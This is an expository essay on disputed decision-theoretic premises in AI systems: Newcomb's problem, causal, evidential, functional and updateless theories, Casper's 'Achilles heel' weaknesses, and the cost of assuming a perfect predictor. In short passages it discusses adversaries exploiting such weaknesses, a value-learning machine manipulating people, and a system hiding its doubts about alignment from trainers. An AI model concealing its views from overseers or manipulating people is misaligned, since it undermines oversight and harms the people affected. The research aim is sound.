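# Contested philosophical assumptions built into AI decision procedures

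## Decision procedures, decision theories and Newcomb's problem

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what will happen. Economists, statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists all work on it. Computer scientists need it in practice because a machine that acts must have a *decision procedure*, the steps by which it uses what it knows to select an action. Those steps can rest on premises that philosophers dispute, for example that other agents can predict one's choices, or that a choice can be evidence about things it does not cause. If a system treats such a premise as settled and the premise is false, the system can reason correctly from it and still act badly.

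### Utility, credence and expected utility

A decision problem consists of acts, states and outcomes. The acts are the agent's options, the states are the ways the world might be that matter to the choice, and each act produces an outcome in each state. *Utility* is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. It need not be proportional to money. *Decision Theory FAQ* (Muehlhauser and crazy88, 2013) gives the example of a penniless person for whom having nothing has utility 0, $1 million has utility 1,000 and $3 million has utility 1,500. An even chance of $3 million or nothing averages $1.5 million, but its average utility is only 750, so this person does better to take a sure $1 million.

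*Credence* is the probability an agent assigns to a claim. An act's *expected utility* is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence that the outcome will occur if the agent performs the act. Philosophers disagree about how to interpret this "if".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose, for illustration, that passing is worth 10 to him and the effort of studying lowers his utility by 2. His credence that he will pass is 0.9 if he studies and 0.5 if he does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7, and not studying has 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so he should study.

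The student has a bad argument for not studying: he will either pass or fail, and in either case studying is wasted effort. On the numbers above, not studying is better by 2 in each state, so decision theorists say that it *dominates* studying. The argument fails because studying changes the chance of passing, and dominance is a safe guide only where the states are independent of the acts. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz requires any adequate table of a decision to meet this condition. Nobody disputes the condition, but philosophers disagree about what kind of independence it requires.

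### Where an assumption can sit

A *decision theory* is a view about which action is rational. A decision procedure is the way an agent arrives at an action, and an agent can meet a theory's standard in any way, including by habit or luck. Theory and procedure are easy to confuse because one formula can serve as both. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) point out in *Functional Decision Theory* that a theory's equation can be read as a constraint on an agent's probabilities, as advice on how to picture each option, or as an algorithm for a machine to follow line by line. They also concede that no agent could run the algorithm on a realistic model of the world, because it would have to search through every possible action. A real system has to approximate, so its procedure includes shortcuts that may not be part of any decision theory.

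A *built-in assumption* is a premise that the procedure relies on and cannot revise, or can revise only with difficulty, in response to evidence. A probability of exactly 0 or 1 can be such an assumption. When evidence E arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the agent's credence in a hypothesis H by P(E | H) / P(E), the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis divided by its overall probability. Evidence a thousand times more likely under H than under its rival raises a credence of 0.001 to about one half, but no evidence can change a credence of 0 or 1. An agent that values its acts by conditional probabilities also cannot evaluate an act it is certain it will not perform, because conditioning on an event of probability zero means dividing by zero. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that, with priors this extreme, such an agent might do anything, regardless of what it knew about the world.

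A list of hypotheses can also leave out the truth. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) sketches an algorithm whose programmer supplies a list of computer programs, each a candidate description of the universe. The algorithm picks the output that makes those programs run in the way it most prefers. If the real universe matches none of them, no input will add it to the list. Someone inspecting the system's credences would find no suspicious zero, because the missing hypothesis has no credence at all. This is called *misspecification*, a term that also covers a model that includes the true situation but gives it a badly wrong probability. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately set misspecification aside, remarking that one could give an agent a model of checkers when it is playing chess, but the result would reveal little about the agent's skill at deciding. That is reasonable for comparing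 theories, but an engineer cannot ignore the problem, because the system will still act on the checkers model.

The procedure also needs a rule for evaluating acts. Even an agent with sensible credences and a complete list of hypotheses has to turn them into a ranking of its options, and philosophers have proposed several incompatible ways to do so. Observations normally change only the inputs to the rule, so a system could study predictors for years and still apply the same rule to everything it learned about them.

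A premise is *contested* if informed people disagree about it, *false* if it misdescribes how things are, and *hard-coded* if a programmer has written it in so that nothing the system observes can alter it. These properties are distinct. The rules of arithmetic in a pocket calculator are hard-coded, true and uncontested. A navigation map that shows a demolished bridge is false but uncontested, and the next update will correct it. The premise that rational agents weigh only what their acts cause is contested but may be true, and a designer can hard-code it or leave room for doubt. Two people can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about such a premise, so it is unclear what observation would show either of them to be wrong.

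### Newcomb's problem

The best-known disagreement of that kind concerns a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the forecast. Nozick added that the predictor also leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to choose at random.

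| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

According to the dominance argument, the agent should take both boxes. The million is already in the box or it is not, and nothing the agent does now will change that. Either way, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more.

The argument from expected utility depends on *predictor accuracy*, the probability that the prediction is correct. Suppose this is 99 per cent whichever act the agent chooses, and dollars stand for utility, as they do for Yudkowsky and Soares. One-boxing then has an expected utility of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (The figure of $999,000 in one place in their paper is a slip.) Two-boxing has an expected utility of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so the agent should take one box.

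In the student example, not studying came out ahead in each state, but the dominance argument failed because studying helps the student pass. Two-boxing also comes out ahead in each state, but the choice doesn't affect what is in the opaque box. It does provide evidence about what is there. The states are causally independent of the acts but probabilistically dependent on them, and the ordinary examples of decision theory had never forced anyone to say which kind of dependence mattered. The standard account in 1969 was Richard Jeffrey's, which weights each payoff by the agent's credence in it conditional on the act. According to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) of Ellery Eells's *Rational Decision and Causality*, Nozick framed the puzzle as a conflict between that account and the principle of dominance.

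Two-boxing no longer dominates if the table is redrawn so that its states are "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong". It then yields $1,000 against $1,000,000 for one-boxing if the forecast is right, and $1,001,000 against nothing if it is wrong. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that dominance still settles the problem, because it need only apply to one accurate table, and the original table is accurate. This persuades only readers who already think that the relevant kind of independence is causal.

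Nozick reported that almost everyone finds the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over what it is. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, with 39.0 per cent favouring two boxes and 31.2 per cent favouring one.

One-boxers ask why two-boxers end up poorer if two-boxing is rational. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor pays people for being irrational, so the payoffs don't show which choice is rational. They can accept that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor arrives, and still hold that two-boxing is the rational act once the boxes are in place. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a problem can be rigged to favour a silly theory. For example, a predictor could reward people for following the rule of picking whichever option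 comes first in the alphabet. But they say Newcomb's predictor responds only to the act it expects, not to how the agent chooses it, so anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box. A two-boxer will reply that the boxes are already filled by the time of the choice, so taking only one cannot affect whether the million is there.

Not all two-boxers rely on dominance. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells use counterexamples to argue that the causal dominance principle is false. They instead defend two-boxing with a principle that links rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value.

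### How the theories evaluate the two acts

Yudkowsky and Soares write expected utility in a form that all sides can accept: for each possible outcome, take its probability in the hypothetical situation where the agent performs the act, multiply it by the outcome's utility, and add the results. The theories differ over how to construct the hypothetical. The student should study under any of the theories, provided that studying is correlated only with what it causes. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, describes the disagreements as confined to niche cases. Such cases may be more common for machines. Humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves or oracular predictors, as MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, whereas other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI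 system's code and weights.

**Causal decision theory** (CDT) is the view that an agent should judge an act by what it would cause. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the agent maximises E[U | do(A = a), O = o], where U is utility, A is the act and o is what the agent has observed. The *do* operator sets the act as if from outside, updates everything causally downstream of it and leaves everything else unchanged. The prediction is not downstream of the act, so the agent's credence p that the opaque box is full is the same under either act. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000, so the agent takes both boxes whatever the value of p.

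Older versions of CDT reach the same verdict without Pearl's graphs. In David Lewis's version, the agent averages over "dependency hypotheses", which are full accounts of how the things it cares about depend causally on what it does. Two of these matter in Newcomb's problem. Whatever the agent does, the box is full under one and empty under the other. Two-boxing gains $1,000 more than one-boxing under each.

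**Evidential decision theory** (EDT) is the view that an agent should judge an act by the outcomes it can expect given that it performs the act. The agent maximises E[U | A = a, O = o], which uses ordinary conditional probability where CDT uses an intervention. MacDermott and colleagues describe this as choosing the act with the best "news value". One-boxing is strong evidence that the opaque box contains the million, so the expected payoffs are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. The agent therefore takes one box, provided that it was not already certain what it would do. EDT is also easier to apply, because an agent can estimate the probabilities by watching similar agents choose. CDT requires something like a randomised trial, in which an experimenter assigns acts in a way the predictor could not foresee.

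Some evidential theorists reject that verdict. Eells argued that a rational agent's beliefs and desires cause both its choice and the prediction. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires therefore learns nothing more about the prediction from its choice. The box is then equally likely to be full whichever act the agent chooses, so EDT also favours taking both boxes. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the inner sign that the agent supposedly notices. Critics object that some agents lack the self-knowledge it requires, and that a predictor may know more about how an agent decides than the agent does.

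**Functional decision theory** (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares introduced, is the view that an agent should choose as if fixing the output of its decision algorithm wherever that algorithm is run or modelled. They compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will the other, because both compute the same function, even though neither influences the other. An accurate predictor's model of the agent is in effect a second calculator. The FDT agent therefore chooses the act a that maximises E[U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)], where P is its probabilities, G its map of dependencies and x its observations. The do operator marks an intervention on the output of the agent's decision function. Changing that output changes both the act and the prediction, so the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

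FDT gives the same figures as EDT, but for a different reason. An FDT agent would not treat a correlation between its act and the box's contents as a reason to take one box if nothing modelled or ran its algorithm. FDT depends instead on the map G, which has to show how other things would differ if a mathematical function had an output it does not actually have. Nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to draw such a map, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

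An **updateless procedure** follows the plan judged best before the agent made its observations. This plan, called a *policy*, maps every possible observation to an action. McAllister (2011) gives an exact version in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. For every mapping f, the algorithm computes EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E), where E runs over the possible histories of the world and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. It keeps the mapping with the highest EU, f\*. When it receives an input X, it returns f\*(X) without further calculation.

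An updateless agent can still respond to evidence. Dai's example is an agent that must state the probability of drawing a red ball from an urn of five red and five white balls. The best mapping from observations to answers gives one half at first and four ninths after a red ball is drawn, just as Bayesian updating would. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) point out more generally, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, that an agent that selects policies can always imitate one that conditions on what it sees, but the reverse does not hold.

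An updateless agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, and it can do so on purely causal grounds. MacDermott and colleagues treat updatelessness as a separate question from whether an agent conditions or intervenes, so CDT can be updateless. In their diagram of the problem, the agent's decision rule causes both the act and the prediction. Intervening on the act, as ordinary CDT requires, leaves the prediction unchanged. Intervening on the rule changes the prediction as well, and a rule of one-boxing is worth $990,000. This result depends on the agent reasoning from a point before the predictor examines it. From that point, even a strict causal theorist would want to be an agent that leaves the $1,000 behind, and the updateless agent later does so.

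## What a philosophical bug is and whether intelligence removes it

The updateless agent leaves $1,000 behind because of a premise about the standpoint from which it should judge its choices. If the premise is wrong, the agent has wasted the money even though it calculated correctly. A *philosophical bug* is a built-in assumption like this one, about a disputed philosophical question, that produces bad decisions when it is false.

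The phrase "philosophical bug" has no settled source, and writers on AI safety use several names for similar ideas. One commenter on Casper's blog post *Pitfalls for AI Systems via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* proposed planting "philosophical landmines", puzzles that are simple to state but might halt a hostile machine because solving them takes infinite computation. Another replied that a machine these puzzles could stop would probably run into them on its own, and that machines they would barely slow down are more worrying. A machine with a philosophical bug is of this more worrying kind, because the bug does not stop it from acting.

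### How it differs from other faults

*(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong, 2016) discusses machines that learn what people value by observing their behavior, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Suppose the designer of such a machine assumes that people are perfectly rational, so that whatever they say or do reveals what they want. If someone says he is as happy as he could possibly be because a gunman ordered him to, a sensible observer would think he was lying. Armstrong points out that the machine would conclude that people really like being threatened this way.

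The machine's fault is in a premise about how behaviour relates to value. Its observations are correct, its reasoning is valid, and its goal of giving people what they want may be exactly what the designer intended. Few people would defend the premise in so strong a form, but philosophers disagree about what makes something a person's real preference and not a mistake. Watching more people would not correct the machine, because the premise determines what it learns from watching them. A machine that considered other premises might not do much better. Someone who picks apples may like them, or may dislike them and pick them out of irrational habit, and the behaviour is the same. The commenter jessicata, who raised this case, suggested that no amount of data might be enough to identify the right combination of values and irrationality.

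An ordinary factual error is easier to correct. A warehouse robot that believes a shelf holds forty boxes when it holds thirty will detect the error when it counts them.

If the designer has specified the wrong goal, the system may have no false beliefs. A cleaning robot that earns a point for each gram of dust it picks up can correctly predict that it will earn more by emptying its bag on the carpet and picking the dust up again. The designer's mistake was to award points for picking up dust rather than for keeping the carpet clean.

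Incoherent preferences lead to losses by the agent's own standards. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a dollar to swap a drink for one it prefers. If it starts with tea, someone can sell it juice, then coffee, then tea again, leaving it with the same drink and $3 poorer.

An agent makes a mistake of reasoning when its conclusion does not follow from its own premises. Suppose one person in a thousand has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy people. A system that takes a positive result to mean a 95 per cent chance of disease has made this kind of mistake. Among a thousand people there will be about fifty false alarms and one real case, so the chance is about 2 per cent. The system could discover the mistake by checking its working, but the machine that believes the man at gunpoint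 would find no error in its own, however long it checked.

The harm a false premise does depends on the rest of the procedure. Armstrong feared that a value-learning machine would manipulate people into confirming whichever values were easiest to satisfy. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that he could not construct a Bayesian agent that would do this. A machine that believes people's statements reliably track fixed preferences also believes it cannot change those statements, so it has no reason to try.

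A numerical example from jessicata supports him. The machine assigns a 40 per cent chance that a person likes heroin, which would make a dose worth 5 to him, and a 60 per cent chance that he dislikes it, which would make it worth −5. The expected value of a dose is therefore 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1. The machine also assigns an 80 per cent chance that his later report of what he likes will be correct, whether or not he has had the dose. Giving it would provide no extra information, so the machine leaves him alone. Armstrong answered that the machine might explain a forced user's later craving by supposing that he had always wanted heroin if someone forced it on him. This would make the user appear perfectly rational and let the machine predict his approval before giving him the drug. Coercion is therefore useful to Armstrong's machine, which assumes perfect rationality, but not to jessicata's,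 which allows for mistaken reports and expects the dose to leave the person's tastes unchanged.

### The Achilles heel hypothesis

It is natural to expect a sufficiently intelligent system to notice a bad premise and drop it. If a human can see that a choice is foolish, a superintelligent machine ought to see it too. Casper disputes this in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, which he published in 2020 and revised until 2023. He defines an Achilles heel as a "decision theoretic delusion" that meets four conditions:

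- **Implantability:** design or training can introduce it.
- **Stability:** it remains in the system over time.
- **Impairment:** it causes failures in niche situations.
- **Subtlety:** it does not significantly harm performance in typical situations.

The hypothesis is that even a highly successful goal-directed agent can have such weaknesses and keep them. This is plausible because the weaknesses can be subtle. Suppose a false premise costs a trading system $1,000 in a situation that arises once in a million decisions. The average cost is a tenth of a cent per decision, which neither training nor competition is likely to detect. But an adversary who knows about the premise can create the situation as often as he likes. Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* makes the related point that good performance under test conditions does not justify high confidence in a system,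 and that a single poor decision by a superintelligent system at a critical moment could be catastrophic.

One of the nine candidates in Casper's survey comes from the foundations of statistics. Frequentists treat probabilities as long-run frequencies and cannot assign one to a quantity they know nothing about. Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief and would assign that quantity a subjective prior. Both approaches are useful, and they often give similar answers in typical problems.

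Now suppose that a system avoids subjective priors. It picks one of two envelopes at random, given that each contains at least $8 and that one contains twice as much as the other. Call the amount in its own envelope X. With no prior over X, the system treats the odds as independent of X and assigns equal probability to the other envelope containing 2X or X/2. The average is ½ × 2X + ½ × X/2 = 5X/4. Swapping seems to gain X/4, which is at least $2, so the system will pay $1 to swap. It can then use the same reasoning to pay another dollar to swap back, and so on indefinitely.

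A Bayesian avoids the paradox because the odds depend on X. Suppose the envelopes are equally likely to contain $8 and $16 or $16 and $32. There is a one-in-four chance of holding $8, where a swap gains $8, a one-in-four chance of holding $32, where a swap loses $16, and a one-in-two chance of holding $16, where a swap gains $4 on average. The expected gain from swapping is therefore 2 − 4 + 2 = 0.

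Casper concedes that a system without priors need not fall into the trap, because it could also see that swapping is pointless when the case is symmetric. It might then hold two contradictory conclusions. People often cope well with contradictions, but he is unsure whether a machine would.

### What would count against the hypothesis

According to Casper, one could falsify the hypothesis by showing that developers could rarely or never build a system of at least human-level general intelligence with these "obvious" failure modes. That would be very hard to show, because no number of sound systems would rule out building an unsound one. A single system at that level with one lasting weakness would confirm the hypothesis. An unsuccessful search for weaknesses would not prove much either, since ordinary use does not reveal subtle ones. The hypothesis is easy to accept because it claims only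 that intelligence does not guarantee good decisions. An engineer also needs to know how often normal training produces such a weakness and how long it lasts.

Casper gives reasons for optimism that such weaknesses will not last. A system may overcome some of them by learning about them, perhaps from his paper. He also thinks that most would not survive by default once a system starts building successors, because a successor may not go through the unusual training that implanted the weakness. An agent that uses any reasonably useful decision theory to decide which theory to adopt will also reject that theory's mistakes. For example, a causal decision theorist that expects to meet Newcomb's predictor would rewrite its own code so that it takes one box.

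But the agent must use its present theory to decide whether to make the change. By causal standards, the agent benefits from rewriting its code only if the predictor has not yet examined it. If the boxes are already in place, the agent declines for the same reason it takes both boxes. One-boxers will say the agent has kept its bug, but two-boxers will deny that it had one.

This disagreement is also a problem for Casper's claim that the weaknesses he describes lead to "obviously irrational" decisions. He judges decision theories only by whether a utility maximiser would want to commit to them in advance. CDT and EDT both fail that standard in some cases, and he lists both as Achilles heels. Causal decision theorists can accept that CDT fails it and still defend two-boxing once the boxes are in place. Casper acknowledges that people disagree about what makes a decision theory optimal, but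 he does not argue for his own standard. Anyone who adopts it has to conclude that the 39 per cent of philosophers who favour two boxes are under an obvious delusion.

A theory can lose in some situation without being defective. Casper gives the example of "mind police", a powerful being that destroys any agent it judges to be using decision theory X. X can be any theory, including the correct one. Every agent therefore meets the impairment condition in some situation that an adversary could devise, so the hypothesis needs some limit on which situations count.

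The envelope case is more convincing. The system's goal is to make money, but it ends up with one of the same two envelopes and less money, which neither frequentists nor Bayesians would recommend. In other cases it is safer to claim only that the system will lose a certain amount if its premise is false. People who disagree about the premise can still agree on that, provided that they measure the loss in the same way. They don't in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers compare the two-boxer's $1,000 with the million that one-boxers usually collect, and two-boxers compare it with the empty box that the same agent would have got by taking only one.

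### Competence in practice and error in philosophy

Wei Dai, who devised the updateless approach, has a more general reason to doubt that philosophical ability will keep pace with other abilities. The reason appears in two places: Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, and an earlier exchange in the comments on Armstrong's post. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. A good long-term future depends on getting the right answers to hard philosophical questions, including questions about what people should value.
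2. AI helps with some activities more than others, and sooner.
3. In the past it has helped first with the activities that people understand best in computational or mathematical terms, such as scientific calculation, finding proofs and playing chess.
4. People do not understand in this way what they are doing when they try to work out their values, and they do not know how to recognise a correct answer.
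5. Moral philosophy is therefore likely to be one of the last activities to benefit, and until it does, powerful systems may act on bad answers.

Premise 3 looks weaker than it did in 2016, because language models learned to discuss philosophy from the same human text as everything else. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' answers below those of doctoral students but above those of most undergraduates. Premise 4 has held up better. Developers can reward a model for solving a mathematical problem because they can check the solution, but Newcomb's problem has no established answer to check against. In an interview with the research group Forethought, Dai discussed whether frontier systems' philosophical competence must lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

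A system that lagged in this way might not know it. One commenter on the essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* saw a small chance that such a situation could still lead to a pause in AI development, if the systems themselves realised that they were bad at philosophy and understood the strategic implications. The commenter thought they would probably lack this competence too, though it might be somewhat easier to give them than competence in philosophy.

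General intelligence may, however, bring philosophical ability with it. Bentham's Bulldog observes that evolution selected for reproduction, not for solving Newcomb's problem, yet it gave people a general capacity to reason. People have since used that capacity to establish some philosophical results, such as that logical positivism (roughly, the doctrine that only logical truths and testable claims are meaningful) is false. Developers, unlike evolution, could aim directly at philosophical competence. Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at perhaps 60 per cent that the world could, in principle, build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

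The same essay contains the most serious doubt about this hope. Careful reflection may only make a system's beliefs more consistent with each other, in which case a system with a wrong assumption built in will remain wrong. More intelligence would help the system work out what follows from the assumption, and a capable system would then act on those consequences more thoroughly than a less capable one.

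Bentham's Bulldog describes two ways of doing better. In one, the "escalating ladder", philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their arguments, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. The best systems then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on the fact that people can usually recognise better philosophy than they can produce. It would still not settle a question on which the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian argued equally well. Fin Moorhouse, of Forethought, is sceptical that this sort of repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

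The other proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is for developers to train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, for instance by giving different weight to intuition or simplicity. They would find out which did best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then ask it the questions that nobody can check. This might expose a system that reasons carelessly, but it would miss an Achilles heel too subtle to show up in everyday use. Two systems that differed only over Newcomb's problem, for example, would get the same score, because answering questions in physics and mathematics doesn't require a position on that problem.

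### Leaving the questions to later systems

Even if Dai is right about the lag, people may be able to leave many philosophical questions for later, as Christiano argued in the comments on Armstrong's post. He rejected the view that people must resolve a wide range of these questions before they build AI because they will have to lock in the answers when they build it. He accepted that ignorance could be harmful in some decisions, such as how to trade haste against the risk of extinction, how to allow for strange physics, or how to bargain effectively. But he tentatively estimated that philosophical errors would do only modest damage over the next "subjective century", a century as those doing the thinking experience it. He was more confident that people should treat the control of AI as a separate problem from *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how to do it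 well.

Christiano attributed a compatible view to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, while warning that he might have misunderstood him. On this view, people have preferences about how to deliberate on moral questions. A machine could learn to deliberate in ways they endorse without needing to learn a finished theory of, say, how large the population should be. Dai did not object to work on this approach and saw no obviously better use of Christiano's time, but complained that other researchers gave policymakers the impression that the philosophical difficulties did not exist.

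Waiting is reasonable if nothing the system does in the meantime depends on the answer. A system can remain undecided between CDT and EDT, but if it faces Newcomb's problem tomorrow, it will have to take one box or two, and its choice will in effect follow one theory or the other. Christiano's estimate is therefore partly a forecast that such choices will be rare, or will do little harm if the system gets them wrong, during the early period of advanced AI. He offered it as a tentative judgement and gave no calculation.

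Waiting also requires a suitable system to hand the questions to. This is most difficult when no test can settle a question and its answer helps determine what would count as a catastrophic mistake. Examples include what makes a belief rational and which decision theory is correct. Suppose developers instruct the first advanced systems to do whatever is most reasonable. A system can ask copies of itself what that means, but the copies share its standards. To study its developers' views and improve on them, it needs some idea of what would be an improvement. Even if it has a record of accurate forecasts, it needs a further principle to show that its methods are also right about matters nobody can check.

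Each generation of AI systems will inherit its starting attitudes from the one before, so handing philosophical questions over to them can go well only if the first systems' attitudes are sound. Good behaviour is weak evidence that they are. A system might never try to seize power, and might excel wherever people can check its work, yet approach the questions where they can't check its answers in a way that its makers would reject on reflection.

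People would not have to find the answers first if the early systems could reconsider their own standards in ways that people would endorse. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* treats this ability as an important part of AI alignment, because AI systems will face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them. Achieving it would require less than solving philosophy in advance, but more than Christiano's separation of the two problems suggests.

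Alignment training may make the demand harder to meet. Nobody has settled what values are or whether there are objective moral truths, so a philosophically competent system should be uncertain about both. If there are objective moral truths, they may conflict with what humans want. If a system's real values are those it would hold after ideal reflection, they may differ from those of any human. A competent system would therefore have some doubt about whether it ought to be aligned with humans. Training that penalises this doubt could push the system towards an unjustified certainty, for example that there are no moral truths. The developers would then have introduced a philosophical bug while trying to make the system safe. The system might instead keep its doubts and learn to hide them.

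The argument assumes that a system's philosophical beliefs affect what it does, but developers might be able to prevent that. They could build some systems to do philosophical research, with no stake in the outcome, and others to follow instructions, with no philosophical goals. A person may also keep a promise while unsure whether it was wise, and a system might treat its commitment to humans similarly. Under either arrangement, someone still has to decide how much philosophical conclusions should change what systems do, and a mistaken premise could enter there.

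## The assumption that the predictor is perfect

Writers on Newcomb's problem often assume, for simplicity, that the predictor is perfect. This rarely matters when the transparent box holds $1,000 and the other may hold $1,000,000, because an evidential reasoner takes only one box whether the predictor is right every time or only two times in three. With different sums, a system that keeps the assumption can lose hundreds of thousands of dollars on a single choice.

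### Four meanings of "perfect"

Someone who calls a predictor perfect may mean that it *has never erred*, which is a claim about the past. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the predictor, Omega, has been right on all 100 observed occasions, both about people who took one box and about people who took two. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. After 100 successes in 100 trials, it gives a probability of 101/102, or about 0.99, that the next prediction will be correct.

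A predictor is *very accurate* if it has a high probability of being correct, whichever choice the agent makes. It may still be wrong on any given occasion.

An agent may also believe that the predictor *is certainly correct this time*, meaning it assigns credence 1 to the claim that the forecast matches its choice. The agent can be certain of this even if the predictor has no general skill. For example, someone who has looked under a cup and seen a coin heads up can be certain that a friend's guess of heads is correct, even if the friend guessed at random.

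A friend who correctly guesses that a coin will land heads could still have guessed tails. A predictor that *could not err* is one whose forecast would have matched the agent's choice whatever the agent had chosen. *Newcomb's Hidden Regress* (Maitzen and Wilson, 2003) likewise distinguishes "inerrant" from "infallible" predictors.

No record, however long, proves that a predictor could not err, so a programmer who sets the predictor's accuracy to exactly 1 goes beyond any evidence a record could provide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* distinguishes psychological certainty, roughly being completely convinced, from epistemic certainty, roughly having evidence that justifies being so. The program would have the equivalent of psychological certainty, whatever its evidence.

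### How accurate the predictor needs to be

Let K be the visible sum and M the sum that may be in the opaque box. An evidential reasoner needs two probabilities: that the predictor forecasts one-boxing if the agent takes one box, and that it forecasts one-boxing if the agent takes two. Call these a and b. One-boxing has an expected payoff of aM, and two-boxing has an expected payoff of K + bM. One-boxing is better if aM > K + bM, which rearranges to:

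P(predicts one-box | one-box) − P(predicts one-box | two-box) > K/M

The left-hand side measures how much the forecast varies with the choice. If the predictor has the same accuracy q for both choices, then a = q and b = 1 − q, so the difference is 2q − 1. The condition becomes:

q > 1/2 + K/(2M)

| Visible sum K, with M = $1,000,000 | Accuracy above which an evidential reasoner takes one box |
|---|---|
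| $1,000 | 0.5005 |
| $100,000 | 0.55 |
| $500,000 | 0.75 |
| $900,000 | 0.95 |
| $990,000 | 0.995 |

The threshold of 0.5005 for the standard payoffs is well known. The blog post *against newcomb* (2025) quotes it from the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez and notes that people arguing about the rational choice generally agree that any accuracy above it is enough. Few of them therefore worry about the exact value of q.

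For an evidential reasoner, the accuracy at which the best choice switches depends only on the ratio of the two sums. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) uses $1 and $10, and concludes that one-boxing makes less sense when accuracy falls from 100 to 80 per cent, which lowers its expected payoff from $10 to $8. One-boxing is still the better choice for an evidential reasoner, because two-boxing is worth only $3, and it remains so until accuracy falls to 55 per cent. The best choice also switches at 55 per cent in the experiment with learning agents in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026).

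These thresholds apply when utility is proportional to money. An agent that values each extra dollar less the more it has needs a more accurate predictor to justify one-boxing, because one-boxing risks leaving it with nothing. If its utility is the square root of its winnings, the threshold rises from 0.5005 to about 0.508 for a visible sum of $1,000, and from 0.95 to about 0.964 for $900,000.

### What the assumption can cost

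Suppose an evidential agent has q = 1 built in, and the transparent box holds $900,000. The agent expects $1,000,000 from one-boxing and $900,000 from two-boxing, so it takes one box. But the predictor is in fact right only 80 per cent of the time. The true expected payoffs are:

- **One box:** 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000
- **Both boxes:** 0.8 × $900,000 + 0.2 × $1,900,000 = $1,100,000

The assumption costs the agent an average of $300,000 each time it faces this choice. Its arithmetic was correct, and its decision rule would have given the right answer by evidential standards if it had used the predictor's true accuracy.

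Tests with the usual sums would not reveal the problem. With $1,000 in the transparent box, an agent that assumes q = 1 and an agent that knows q is 0.8 both take one box. They choose differently only when the transparent box holds more than $600,000, so the assumption meets Casper's condition that an Achilles heel should not affect typical situations. An adversary who knew about the assumption could put $999,999 in the transparent box, and the agent that assumes q = 1 would still take only the other box.

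A causal decision theorist agrees that the agent should have taken both boxes, but rejects this way of working out why. The calculation uses the probability that the opaque box is full *given each choice*, whereas a causal theorist uses the same probability for both choices. Two-boxing is then worth $900,000 more than one-boxing whatever the value of q, so there is no threshold above which one-boxing is better. If q were 0.99, the evidential reasoner would be right by its own standards to take one box, expecting $990,000 rather than $910,000. The causal theorist would say it had given up $900,000, just as it had when q was 0.8.

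The two sides therefore disagree about how much the mistake costs, but both regard it as a mistake. This makes the example more useful than the standard problem. One-boxers usually defend their choice by pointing out that people who take one box end up richer, but here those who take both boxes end up with an average of $300,000 more.

### Con men and perfect records

In the forum discussion *Is Omega Impossible?*, one participant objected that 100 correct predictions out of 100 is "pathetic" evidence that Omega is not a con man. Stage magicians regularly produce a signed card from a sealed envelope, and audiences know it is a trick. He feared that an AI system that took Omega at face value might also accept a con man as a god.

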